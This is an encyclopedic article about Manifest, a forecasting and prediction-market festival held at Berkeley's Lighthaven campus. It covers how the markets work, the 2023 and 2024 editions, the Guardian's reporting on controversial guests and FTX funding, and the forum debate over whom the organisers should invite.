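# Manifest: Manifold's forecasting festival at Lighthaven and the dispute over its guests

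## How the festival began: Manifold, Lighthaven and the first edition in 2023

Manifest is a yearly weekend festival in Berkeley, California, about forecasting and prediction markets. Manifold, a company whose website lets people bet play money on future events, held the first edition in September 2023. Manifund, a grant-making programme started by Manifold co-founder Austin Chen, has since become a co-host. The festival includes talks, workshops, games and betting, and draws economists, traders, bloggers, journalists and people who study the risks of AI. A public dispute arose in 2024 over some of the speakers the organisers had invited.

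### How a bet becomes a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Typically a share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents corresponds to a 20% chance. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who favours prediction markets, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* that the price should track the real odds. Traders who think a share is underpriced can expect to profit by buying it, which pushes the price up, and those who think it is overpriced can bet the other way. Traders have a reason to bet unless the price equals their own estimate of the probability.

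Suppose that a festival has advertised a guest, and that a share paying 1 mana (the unit of Manifold's play money) if the guest turns up costs 0.70. A trader who puts the chance at 85% expects to gain 0.30 with probability 0.85 and to lose 0.70 with probability 0.15:

0.85 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.255 − 0.105 = 0.15

That is 0.15 mana a share, the trader's 0.85 minus the price. A hundred shares at that price would cost 70 mana and return either 100 or nothing, for an average gain of 15. In practice, a large order moves the price. According to Manifold's FAQ, the site first matches a purchase against other users' standing offers, then sells shares through an automated market maker, a program that charges more as people buy. The trader has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 0.85, when another share would bring no expected gain. Someone who thinks the guest is only 60% likely to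 come will buy shares in "no".

The organisers run this kind of market on their own guest list. On the website for Manifest (2025), they introduced the notable guests with the line "They told us they're coming - bet on whether they will!" and put a percentage beside each name. Most of those markets, including the one on the statistician Nate Silver, ended at 100%, but those on the author Michael Lewis and on Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of the real-money exchange Kalshi, ended at 0%. The organisers also ran markets on guests for the first edition in 2023. Accrue's *Manifest Conference* (2026), a third-party list of the organisers' markets, shows the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at 100% for that year, and Julia Galef and Philip Tetlock, two well-known writers on judgement and forecasting, at 0%. The busiest market, with 165 traders, was on how many people would attend.

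A guest knows better than anyone else whether he has booked a flight, and could bet on it. Many in this community see such betting as a merit because it brings the best information into the price. Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who attended in 2023, saw one such bet. In excerpts that *Prediction markets covered in the NYT podcast Hard Fork* reproduces, he describes interviewing a man who took out his phone mid-conversation and bet heavily that the newspaper would write about Manifold that year.

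The theory holds only if somebody finds it worth the trouble to correct a wrong price. Alexander acknowledges that this doesn't always happen. He found a small cryptocurrency market, Futuur, that gave only a 75% chance that humans would not reach Mars by 2024. He could have made about $33 by tying up $100 for a year, but he left it alone. Fees, caps on the size of bets and distrust of the site also discourage traders, as do questions that will take decades to settle, because the same money would earn more in shares. The Ringer (2026) reports that different markets give widely different odds on some important questions. By Alexander's reasoning, such gaps should close quickly, because a trader could make a certain profit by buying "yes" where it is cheap and "no" where that is cheap. When a gap stays open, one of these obstacles is presumably deterring traders.

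### Play money and real money

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two big American prediction markets, deal in real money. Their customers bet against one another rather than against a bookmaker, and can sell their positions at any time, according to Fortune (2025). This real-money trading attracts regulators. Kalshi sought approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency for derivatives markets. Polymarket paid the agency $1.4 million to settle a case over running an unregistered trading facility, and moved to Panama, according to The New Critic. Both companies were far smaller in 2023 than they later became.

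Manifold avoided the problem by using mana. Each new user received 1,000 mana free and could buy more, but could not turn it into cash. Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) attributes this restriction to gambling law. At that time users could still donate mana to charity, at a rate of 100 mana to the dollar.

Play money also allowed Manifold to let any user write a question and then rule on the answer, whereas staff choose the questions on most prediction sites. James Grugett, who founded the company with Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen, gave the example of a market on whether one's date would go well when he announced the launch. He admitted that a question's author might judge it dishonestly and leave the bettors with no recourse. He defended the system by arguing that mana is scarce, so people who bet badly run out of it and lose their influence over prices, while good forecasters accumulate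 it.

How well this works is debatable. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compares forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions that appeared both on Manifold and on Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities without trading. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Manifold scored 0.107 and Metaculus 0.084, so Manifold's prices were informative but less accurate than Metaculus's forecasts on these questions, which were not randomly selected. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* is harsher, and criticizes users who ran puppet accounts to enrich themselves and markets that stayed open after everyone knew the answer. Alexander once tried to manipulate a market on whether Chen would face a felony charge, which nobody had reason to expect.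 He bid the probability up from 5% to 95%, and other traders pushed it back to 5% within an hour.

### The organisers and the old hotel

A grant from Alexander's blog got Manifold started, and a meetup for the blog's readers led to its festival. Chen went to the meetup on 6 May 2023 at the former Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, now Lighthaven, and thought a conference there would be fairly easy to run. "Manifest only happened because Lighthaven existed," he wrote in Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*.

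The hotel's new owner, Lightcone Infrastructure, named it Lighthaven. Lightcone is a non-profit led by Oliver Habryka, and the source of the money for the purchase became an issue in 2024. It grew out of the team behind LessWrong, the online forum at the centre of the rationalist community, a network of people concerned with sound reasoning and the risks of AI. Lightcone had just finished renovating the seven buildings. In *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, it quoted roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences, with large discounts, sometimes down to nothing, for events it thought good for the world. It also said it would rent to a wide variety of people. The campus has bedrooms, gardens, offices and many corners to sit in, which mattered to Chen because he thinks corridor conversations are the best part of any conference.

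Chen chose Saul Munn, then in his first year of college, as his partner on the basis of two video calls. They planned the festival in their spare time until a month before it took place. David Chee of Manifold stepped in once it had outgrown the original idea, and Brooke Bowman, who ran a festival called Vibecamp, came to handle community matters and ended up helping wherever she could. Rachel Weinberg, often named with Chen and Munn as an organiser of Manifest, did not join the core team until the 2024 edition. In her account of that year, *Manifesting Manifest* (2024), she reports hearing that the staff spent the weekend of the first edition running after problems.

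Weinberg also co-founded Manifund, which makes grants and, unlike Manifold, is not a prediction market. Weinberg describes its purpose, a little ruefully, as nudging the way effective altruism (EA) funds its projects. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In 2023 the organisers advertised only Manifold as the host; the site for Manifest (2024) names both Manifold and Manifund.

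### Finding the guests

Chen estimates that he spent about 70% of his preparation time writing to people and pleading with them to come. He kept a long list of writers he read obsessively and wanted to meet. Their biographies on the website then helped sell the event to everyone else. He also spent about a day going through his contacts in San Francisco and Berkeley and inviting people he thought should know one another, "even if they knew nothing about forecasting".

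In Manifold's *Suggest speakers for Manifest 2023!* (2023), the organisers offered 500 mana to anyone who suggested a speaker they had not already thought of, if they approved of the person and the person came. Users suggested the economist Tyler Cowen, the novelist David Brin and much of the staff of the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. One bounty went to a user who suggested his own boss, Josh Morrison of the health-policy group 1Day Sooner, and disclosed the connection.

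Munn later gave a more principled reason for looking beyond forecasters. Replying to critics under Manifold's 2024 announcement, he argued that "prediction markets are useless absent something on which to predict", so a gathering of only market enthusiasts would have little to bet on. Outsiders bring in subjects and take prediction markets back to their own fields. This is a fair argument for inviting a geneticist or a financial writer, but not for choosing a particular one. That choice relied on the taste of Chen and a few friends.

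Before the first edition opened, one speaker withdrew because the organisers had invited Richard Hanania, a political writer who had recently disowned some of his past views. Chen replied on 1 September, three weeks before the festival, in Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023). He wrote that he had known of the controversy and had not made the decision lightly. His main reason was that Hanania had supported forecasting platforms and had worked with Manifold on a forecasting tournament. He also said that he believed in second chances and that Manifold meant to be a neutral place for people who disagree. The organisers faced these objections again a year later, about more guests.

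### The weekend of 22 to 24 September 2023

The organisers wavered between calling the event a "forecasting conference", as in the bounty offer, and a "forecasting festival", as on the official page, Manifold's *Manifest* (2023). Chen described it as "Halfway between EAG and Vibecamp", EAG being Effective Altruism Global, the effective altruism movement's conference series. He wanted it to be both intellectual and fun, and he wanted attendees to supply much of it. At Future Forum, an earlier conference he had helped run, he had found that attendees' sessions were among the best, so Manifest had plenty of time and space for them.

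Manifold's *Forecasting Festival* (2023) describes a sample day. It began with an opening session at ten, followed by a fireside chat with Robin Hanson, the George Mason University economist who did much to develop the theory of prediction markets. In the afternoon there was an "Estimathon", a contest in estimating numbers from very few facts, then "speed friending" and a panel of Manifold's founders. The hour before dinner was for chess, poker and betting. After dinner there was a forecasting workshop, then a four-hour murder mystery in which the players ran a low-tech prediction market on the culprit. Everything was optional, and several sessions ran at once. Manifold's *Come to Manifest 2024* (2024) also lists side events, including a night market, a jazz jam, and wrestling in the park with live betting.

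About 250 people came. Besides Hanson and Silver, the advertised guests included Vox's Dylan Matthews, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the streamer Destiny, the sex researcher Aella and the heads of the two real-money companies, Tarek Mansour of Kalshi and Shayne Coplan of Polymarket. Kalshi was also the event's co-sponsor, and Polymarket and a firm called Sovereign were sponsors. Another Manifold listing also includes Metaculus. Students and employees of forecasting organisations got in free.

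On the day of the conference, the CFTC rejected Kalshi's request to offer markets on elections, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023). Pratik Chougule, who lobbies for political prediction markets, told the audience he thought the agency refused because rigging an election would also be financial fraud if people could trade on it, and the agency might then have to decide who had really won. Alexander thought this was a stretch, since a contract can name the source that will determine the result.

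Hanson spoke about why so few institutions use prediction markets. He compared them to steam engines, which people had known of since antiquity but which spread only after someone fitted them to a particular job, pumping water out of coal mines. He suggested hiring as the first such job for prediction markets, with a firm's managers betting on which applicants would later earn good evaluations. In a session with Alexander on prediction markets in journalism, Matthews described the obstacle in his own trade. He said editors like to cite a professor or a fellow of an institute, and are wary of someone whose credential is a good betting record.

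AI was a modest part of the programme. Isabel Juniewicz gave a talk called "Improving AI Benchmarks", and Matthew Barnett also spoke on AI forecasting. Shortly before the event, Manifold's *Manifest 2023* (2023) listed a session with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, among those not yet final. Manifold's first announcement had also named Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of catastrophe from AI, debated Destiny, but by Alexander's account they could find nothing to disagree about and ended up arguing over the Food and Drug Administration, which neither knew much about. AI and prediction markets were more closely connected outside the programme. Roose said on the podcast that he had first seen the markets catch on among AI researchers, who liked to bet on the year machines would match human intelligence.

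That summer Roose had mentioned on air a busy Manifold market on LK-99, a material that a South Korean team believed to conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature, and one of Manifold's founders wrote to invite him to the festival. His article appeared in October. *NYT on the Manifest forecasting conference* quotes its opening, which describes the market that everyone remembered, on whether an orgy would take place during the weekend. The price stood at 28% when he arrived, rose to 47% on the second day and finished at 100%. Bettors can bring about the outcome of such a question themselves, which makes the price hard to read as a forecast. Roose's piece was otherwise friendly, and he took the believers' hopes for better public information seriously.

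Attendees were happier still. The median mark on the feedback form was 10 out of 10, with at least 76 of the 152 respondents giving the top mark. About 100 people did not answer, and those who had enjoyed themselves may well have been more willing to fill in the form. Alexander also noticed a jump in Manifold's users in October and attributed it to the Times article.

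## The 2024 festival and the reports about its guests

The second Manifest took place at Lighthaven from 7 to 9 June 2024 and was more than twice the size of the first. Habryka put the attendance at 600. The organisers raised the price of a standard ticket from $399 to $499 in mid-May but did not change student prices. Austin Chen (2024) reported in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* that attendees gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked on the feedback form whether they would recommend the festival to a friend.

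The festival closed ten days of events on the campus. From 31 May to 2 June Lightcone ran LessOnline, a weekend for rationalist bloggers and their readers. Summer Camp filled the weekdays between LessOnline and Manifest. People worked side by side during the day, and Manifest's website advertised fireside chats, karaoke and games at night. Anyone who bought all three tickets saved $200, and many people came to more than one event.

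The organisers advertised 57 guests, and Chen had invited about two thirds of them himself. The list included Silver, Hanson, Alexander, Patel and Yudkowsky, as well as the philosopher Agnes Callard, Chris Best of the newsletter company Substack and several researchers on AI risk. Kalshi (2024), a sponsor for the second year running, affectionately described the crowd as "effective altruists and degenerate gamblers, tech founders and A.I. doomers".

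### What was on the programme

The Manifest schedule has about 200 entries, including more than a dozen rounds of a party game called Blood on the Clocktower. By a rough count, about three dozen entries were only about forecasting or prediction markets, and more than two dozen were about AI, often along with forecasting. The other two thirds had little to do with either.

Some of the forecasting sessions took up questions left over from the first year. Tom Bennett of Futuur compared play money with real money, using more than 9,500 markets that had run in both forms over six years. The comparison bears directly on whether Manifold loses accuracy by using mana. He also opened a market on the answer and planned to settle it during the talk. A panel discussed the CFTC's new proposal to ban real-money election markets altogether. Javier Prieto spoke about why forecasting had still not caught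 on, and planned to have the audience bet on which remedies would help.

People could also hear about Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, land taxes, the economy of the children's game Neopets, or how a professional gambler gets free cruises from ships' casinos. Chen led a walk to Catholic Mass on Sunday morning.

### Pausing AI, or speeding it up

AI was much more prominent at the 2024 festival than at the first, where it had been a modest part of the program. At noon on Saturday, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, gave a fireside chat in one of the larger halls while Holly Elmore and Brian Chau debated in an attic room whether to pause AI or accelerate it.

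Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Chau was executive director of Alliance for the Future, a non-profit in the effective accelerationism movement, which wants AI developed as quickly and freely as possible. People on Elmore's side generally fear that AI will kill everyone unless researchers first learn to give it human values. People on Chau's side expect AI to relieve poverty and disease, so they think each year of delay prolongs both. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely the catastrophe is and whether a pause would make AI safer or only postpone its benefits. The format required each speaker to defend a view, try to persuade the audience and look for points of agreement.

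Chen had arranged the debate because he was undecided himself. Manifund was connected to one side, though, as the fiscal sponsor of PauseAI US, which means it lent the group its legal status as a charity. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), whose author attended, calls the debate lively. Chau's invitation became part of the dispute a week later.

Two of the speakers, Ben Mann and Keri Warr, came from the AI company Anthropic. Mann spoke about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines a series of "AI Safety Levels" by what a model can do and relies on tests to tell when a model has reached the next level. The following day, Joshua Clymer spoke about a weakness in any such scheme. He argued that it is hard to infer an AI agent's effect on the real world from its score on a test, and he wanted forecasters to help with this. Warr, who had built a prediction market for use inside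 Anthropic, recommended keeping such a market simple and aiming it at decision-makers.

Other sessions covered forecasting by AI. Metaculus announced a tournament for forecasting bots, with $120,000 in prizes, and ran a workshop on building the bots. Danny Halawi said language models were becoming competitive with people at predicting events but were not yet superhuman. Owain Evans proposed testing them without waiting for the future, by training a model only on data up to 2019 and then asking it about Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. With a cut-off of 1900, researchers could see whether the model would reinvent quantum mechanics.

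In the session most awkward for believers in forecasting, Scott Alexander and the Forecasting Research Institute's Josh Rosenberg discussed why people disagree so much about the risk from AI. The institute had run a tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about threats to human survival, then a project that paired up opponents, but neither changed opinions much. Daniel Filan proposed punitive damages for AI accidents that nearly become catastrophes, so that companies would pay for risks before a catastrophe happened.

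Two groups met to discuss *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the coming decade of AI that Leopold Aschenbrenner had published that week. One group set out to turn his claims, such as that the government would take over the AI laboratories, into questions for Manifold or Metaculus. Yudkowsky, who had debated the year before, was scheduled only to auction his hat and tie.

### The Guardian's article

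Objections to the guest list had started before the festival. In the spring, readers of the announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked why the organisers had invited Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates. One reader said the couple had a pro-eugenics reputation. Munn replied that the couple's 2023 panel had been among the best rated.

On 16 June, a week after the festival, the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Wilson and Winston reported a claim that FTX money had helped pay for Lighthaven, and they accused Manifest of giving a platform to racists and eugenicists. A mistake about Lighthaven would not affect the accusation about the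 guests, and some members of the EA Forum complained that people online were discussing only the article's mistakes.

Wilson and Winston cited HuffPost's August 2023 report on the white-nationalist commentary Richard Hanania had written under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Quillette answers that he has apologised, that his views are now close to mainstream liberalism and that he spends much of his time mocking the populist right. Critics on the forum pointed to a more recent statement, not covered by an apology for the older writing, in which he called for more policing, incarceration and surveillance of black people. Hanania attended the festival but had no session on the schedule.

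The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly published a paper called "Defending Eugenics" in 2018. Wilson and Winston called him a eugenicist and described the protests that followed: an open letter from Australian academics, and demonstrations at the University of Pennsylvania when he started work there. Quillette defends him by arguing that he means voluntary choices, such as screening embryos or choosing a spouse for traits one would like in a child, whereas many readers associate the word with forced sterilisation. The distinction matters, though Wilson and Winston did quote his term "non-coercive". Of the guests the article accused, only Anomaly held a session directly about the disputed subject. He predicted that parents would soon select embryos for intelligence and personality, and that this would persuade elites of "the hereditarian view", which holds that such traits are largely inherited.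 His description of the session did not mention race. The organisers had told the Guardian that they did not invite anyone to speak about race and IQ.

Razib Khan, a writer on genetics, had a session on the future of biology. The article criticized him, citing a Gawker report on his contributions to Taki's Magazine, a right-wing webzine, and VDare, an anti-immigration site that Quillette calls white-nationalist. The New York Times dropped him as an opinion writer one day after announcing his appointment. Quillette objects that Wilson and Winston attacked him for where he had published rather than for anything he wrote, and that his contribution to VDare was a single letter.

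Stephen Hsu, a physicist, resigned under pressure as vice-president of research at Michigan State University in 2020, after a union of graduate employees and a student association accused him of promoting scientific racism. His resignation does not prove the accusation. One participant in the forum discussion who criticized some of the invitations considered Hsu a genuinely curious academic whose interests were bound to get him into trouble. At Manifest, Hsu interviewed Hanson for his own podcast, which is also called Manifold.

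The charge against Chau came from a report, published the month before, on his racist and sexist comments online. Its examples included false claims about George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, and the statement that the United States is a "Black supremacist" country. Quillette notes that the report's author had a post at Tarbell, an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, which is one of the largest backers of effective altruist causes and therefore unsympathetic to accelerationists. It also argues that calling Floyd a domestic abuser, when his conviction was for armed robbery, is a small error and not evidence of racism, but it does not address the "Black supremacist" statement.

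The weakest charge was against Hanson, whom Wilson and Winston called "misogynistic". Quillette replies by listing his contributions to economics and futurism, which doesn't really address the accusation. The attendee who criticised the festival the next day also thought the description a bit unfair, but granted that Hanson had written some things in bad taste.

### An attendee's account

That attendee was drafting a review when the Guardian's article appeared, and posted it on the EA Forum on 17 June under a pseudonym, for fear of losing standing among rationalists. *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024) is one person's impression of LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest together. The attendee mostly enjoyed the events and found people friendly and the conversation good, but thought that the organisers had chosen several very controversial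 speakers and that these speakers had attracted their own audience.

The author was comfortable labelling eight of the special guests at LessOnline and Manifest "eugenics/HBD". HBD stands for human biodiversity, a term used by people who believe that human groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, which critics call scientific racism. The author admitted to being no expert and did not name the eight, so readers cannot check the count. Alexander and Hsu were not among them, although the author thought both were sympathetic to some HBD beliefs. According to a commenter, the three events had more than 70 invited speakers in total, so the eight would be about one in nine at most. That is still a large share for a subject with no obvious connection to prediction markets.

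The author's description of the conversations is harder to weigh. According to the author, people curious about HBD dropped hints to new acquaintances, such as professing an interest in "demographics", to see how they would react to remarks about race, and welcomed anyone who did not respond with strong emotion. Some of them, along with others who were merely curious, went to an afterparty at the house of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who argues against democracy. Yarvin had not attended the festival, and the party was not on its schedule. The author found the talk about race there only slightly worse than what people were saying at Manifest after midnight, but the hostility to transgender people much worse.

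Others partly confirmed this. A volunteer who posts as huw had seen much of the same behaviour. He praised the staff and the rest of the event, but said he would have stayed away had he known that such topics were acceptable there. Isa, a black attendee, described in a comment under Chen's post walking past a conversation in which somebody asked Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains", but also found many of the provocative guests very nice in person. Chen had seen nothing that crossed a line, but said that people might behave differently in front of an organiser and that two people had described such incidents on the feedback form. Habryka had seen no bullying or threats.

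The author later revised the review, which had originally used a thinly disguised speaker to illustrate how provocative remarks about the Holocaust can spoil a good subject. After readers recognised the speaker, the author expressed regret for the example, said the speaker was not an antisemite and called the speaker's invitation far more justified than many others. The author would probably come again, especially if the organisers toned down the guest list.

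### The mistakes about Lighthaven

Wilson and Winston made several errors about the organisations involved. They called Manifund a prediction market, an error they could have caught by checking its website. Habryka listed four more problems on Twitter, and Quillette repeats them. He said that no FTX money went into buying Lighthaven, that he was not the registered agent of the company that owns the property, and that this company's sole member was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the non-profit that served as Lightcone Infrastructure's legal home, rather than Lightcone itself. He also said that he never received the request for comment that the journalists reported sending.

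According to Quillette, the Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections. None of them concerned the guests. A reader on the forum noted that even in the corrected article, Habryka's denial did not appear until the tenth paragraph, and his evidence not until about the fiftieth.

The claim about the money came from a lawsuit that FTX and four affiliated companies had filed in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May, more than a month before the article. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, the FTX Foundation and the company that owns the hotel as defendants, and gives the recovery of fraudulent transfers as the main type of claim. Such a claim lets a bankrupt firm recover money it gave away before its collapse to repay its creditors. Fraud here refers to the giver's conduct, and a charity may have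 to pay even if it accepted the money in good faith.

FTX's lawyers wanted back almost $5 million, all of it from 2022. The part most directly connected with the hotel was $1 million, which the FTX Foundation paid in two instalments, in July and August, to a title company, a firm that holds a buyer's deposit until a sale closes. The complaint describes this as a loan that nobody repaid. In October, FTX also gave Lightcone a $1.5 million grant for general support. The lawyers alleged "upon information and belief", a legal formula for something the plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove, that a material part of FTX's grants went towards buying and renovating the hotel. Most of the money for the hotel, $20 million, was a loan from a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

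Habryka acknowledged about $4 million in FTX grants. Lightcone had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and a related forum on AI alignment. The other million was the deposit. The title company was due to return it when the sale closed on 4 November, but FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later and, according to Habryka, the money stayed with the title company. If so, FTX's money secured the purchase but did not pay for it. His denial is therefore narrower than it sounds, and the Guardian's headline, which stated as fact that FTX had funded Lightcone, was closer to the truth than the claim that FTX had bought the hotel.

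The festival's link to this money was slight. Lightcone made a profit from renting it the venue, and Chen said that all the festival's funding had come from tickets and corporate sponsors. Manifold itself had earlier received money from FTX's charitable fund, as a commenter on the attendee's review pointed out.

The parties settled the lawsuit before the end of the year, for $1.7 million according to Oliver Habryka's fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). Tallinn and an affiliated funder provided the money, partly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn's grant programme would withhold half of what it awarded Lightcone until the withheld amount reached $1.29 million. Legal fees took another 15% of what FTX had given, or about $600,000 if the grants totalled $4 million. Habryka still maintained that FTX "never gave us money directly for Lighthaven", but said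 it had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether any of the grants had gone into the hotel.

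## The argument over whom a forecasting festival should invite

Austin Chen answered the critics on the EA Forum on 18 June 2024, two days after the Guardian's article and a day after the attendee's review. He had invited most of the special guests, so he asked angry readers to blame him rather than Rachel Weinberg, Saul Munn or Lighthaven. His post received more than 300 comments.

### Chen's defence

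Chen wanted guests who were notable, had something interesting to share and would enjoy the festival. He thought this mattered much more than whether they had "no skeletons in their closet". He gave a reason for inviting each disputed guest. Hanania had worked with Manifold and had written to the CFTC in support of Kalshi. Chen found some of his tweets "quite distasteful", and would not have invited him based on those alone. The Collinses were energetic speakers, and Chen shared their wish for more children in the world. He had heard Anomaly lecture on screening embryos and was struck by how close the technology was. Stephen Grugett had invited Hsu and Khan, whose work Chen knew less well.

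He also argued that a prediction market festival will attract people who disagree, because nobody can bet unless somebody takes the other side. He hoped that meeting in person would remind opponents that they were all human. This is a good reason to invite Holly Elmore and Brian Chau to debate AI, but a weaker reason to invite someone notorious for remarks about race, because traders in an election market only need to disagree about the election, and they can trade without meeting.

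A couple of months before the festival, the organisers Chen, Weinberg and Munn discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen feared "evaporative cooling", in which provocative people put off reasonable ones and the remaining crowd becomes more provocative. He tried to offset this by inviting people who were "warm, kind and gracious", such as Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He later thought he could have done more of this. But inviting kind people will probably not bring back someone who stays away because of another guest.

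Chen opened his post with the festival's average feedback score of 9.0 out of 10. That is good evidence that most respondents had a very good time, though he didn't say how many people responded. A few could still have had a bad time, since the average would be 9.0 even if one respondent in twenty gave a 2 and the rest averaged just under 9.4. More importantly, the score leaves out people who stayed away because of the guest list, and if they would have disliked the festival, their absence made the score higher.

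### The forecasters who stay away

One of those people was Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who builds forecasting tools and runs an AI think tank. He commented that he would normally be very enthusiastic about Manifest but stayed away because of guests with "edgy" opinions. He wrote that he wanted to "talk about forecasting" and had no wish to help balance those guests out.

Chen replied that he wanted Wildeford to be able to do just that, and that others had managed it. He compared Manifest to a music festival or an anime convention and hoped that somebody else would run a serious forecasting conference. Wildeford took this to mean that people who minded the racism were no fun, a reading he later admitted was uncharitable. Weinberg said he was conflating fun with edginess. The organisers were proud of the fun, such as karaoke and s'mores, and did not think it depended on anyone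 being edgy. She wrote that they could hold a dull conference in a hotel and still invite Hanania, or invite only the kindest people they knew to sing around a fire at Lighthaven. She was right, but her argument also implies that the festival could have dropped Hanania without losing its character.

The fullest case for inviting Hanania came from Tracing Woodgrains, a pseudonymous writer who had been a special guest. Woodgrains agreed that some of what Hanania says is offensive, but argued that he belongs at a prediction market event because he defends such markets in public and tells his mostly right-wing readers when their beliefs are wrong. Hanania had praised Woodgrains's defence of surrogacy and had interviewed him about leaving Mormonism and about his sexuality. Woodgrains wrote that the far right sees Hanania as making abortion, open borders and concern for animals respectable. If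 Wildeford would attend only without Hanania, Woodgrains preferred that Wildeford stay home.

Isa, the black attendee who had overheard the conversation about minorities, had almost stayed away because of Hanania. Isa thought it completely reasonable for a black person to suspect that a conference hosting him might be racist too, and asked people not to dismiss that reaction as a lack of rigour or curiosity. Woodgrains agreed. He wanted different places to have different rules about what people could say, and he thought Manifest's rules suited its purpose.

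The organisers still have to choose between guests. Hanania publishes constantly, so people can read his opinion of prediction markets without attending. A practising forecaster who would have spent the weekend comparing methods with other forecasters is harder to replace. However, Wildeford is only one person, and nobody has counted how many others stay away for his reason, or how many come because the guest list is unusual.

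The exchange became heated enough that a commenter called Linch asked people to remember that the organisers were about three young people under a lot of stress, one of them around seven months pregnant. Wildeford apologised for any distress and said he bore them no ill will. He still thought inviting Hanania was a mistake and would not attend events that gave him a platform.

### An essay and a tweet

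Wildeford at first wrote that Hanania thinks using they/them pronouns is worse than committing genocide, referring to Hanania's 2022 essay "Why Do I Hate Pronouns More Than Genocide?" In the essay, Hanania admits that pronouns make him angrier than genocide does, calls this "deranged" and discusses why people on both left and right get most worked up about issues that aren't the most important. Wildeford crossed out the sentence and apologised after other readers pointed this out.

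He kept another example, a tweet about the arrest of Daniel Penny, who had put Jordan Neely, a black man, in a fatal chokehold on the New York subway. Hanania had called "these people" animals, "whether harassing people in the subway or walking around in suits". Wildeford and others took this to mean black people. A commenter called TheAthenians asked Hanania what he meant, and he said criminals and people who make excuses for them. "Yes, I know how it looks," he added. He said the arrest had made him emotional and he had tweeted without thinking.

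David Mathers replied under Chen's post that only race linked the man on the subway to the lawyer in a suit who had prosecuted Penny. But Hanania's explanation provides another link, since he could regard the first as a criminal and the second as an apologist for crime. Cullen, another commenter, thought Hanania's white-nationalist past meant he no longer deserved a charitable reading. He added that nobody mocks progressive activists for wearing suits, whereas judging black people by their clothes is an old racist habit. Another commenter, Buck, was 75% confident that Hanania had not been referring to black people.

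Jeff Kaufman suspected that the ambiguity was useful to Hanania, who could spread a racist meaning and retreat to the innocent one when challenged. Hanania's own recipe for success, "Always be pushing the envelope", gives the suspicion some support. Nathan Young asked why Hanania didn't delete the tweet, but became less certain that it was racist after several people told him they had not read it that way.

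Nobody on the forum could establish what Hanania had meant by the tweet, but the organisers did not need to know that to decide whether to advertise him. He knew how the tweet looked and left it up, and a black reader wondering whether to buy a ticket would see it without his explanation.

### Beliefs about the people in the room

Both sides kept calling the guests "controversial", and Ben Millwood objected to the word. In a comment on the attendee's review, he listed controversial beliefs that would cause no trouble at Manifest, such as that nuclear power is needed to give up fossil fuels, or that research to make viruses more dangerous creates more risk than it prevents. In his view, racism and transphobia are a problem because the beliefs themselves are "exclusionary", meaning that they hurt people and exclude them from the discussion, not because people disagree about them.

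A commenter called River thought the concept incoherent, because whether Bob stays away over Alice's belief depends on Bob as much as on the belief. Some green activists, for example, would refuse to attend a conference with an advocate of nuclear power. Since any belief would keep someone away, River concluded that Bob may stay at home but should not demand that the organisers drop Alice.

Millwood answered that the beliefs he meant are about people who might be taking part. Ben Stewart tested the idea with an extreme case in which Alice believes that people called Bob are evil aliens whom she should attack whenever she can. River agreed that the organisers could exclude her, but only because she was likely to commit a crime. Kaufman therefore suggested a harder case, in which Alice believes that Bobs have no moral claim on anyone, but she promises to obey the law and treat Bob politely.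 A commenter called Jason doubted that many Bobs would feel safe if other guests were testing strangers' tolerance for anti-Bob remarks and inviting the receptive ones to a party. He also wanted the example to include a history in which people had used such beliefs to deny Bobs their rights. River objected that a more realistic example would only restart the political argument. Jason replied that an abstract one favours the racists, because it leaves out what makes their beliefs threatening.

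River showed that offence alone is a poor test, since anyone can take offence at anything. This objection doesn't defeat Millwood's distinction, which depends on what a belief is about. An advocate of nuclear power says nothing about whether the green activist deserves a hearing. Still, the distinction is hard to turn into a rule for invitations. Nathan Young pointed out elsewhere on the forum that the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of effective altruism, has defended killing some disabled infants. A disabled attendee could reasonably call that exclusionary, and a strict rule would keep Singer out. The distinction also does not settle the case of Anomaly, whose session was about selecting embryos.

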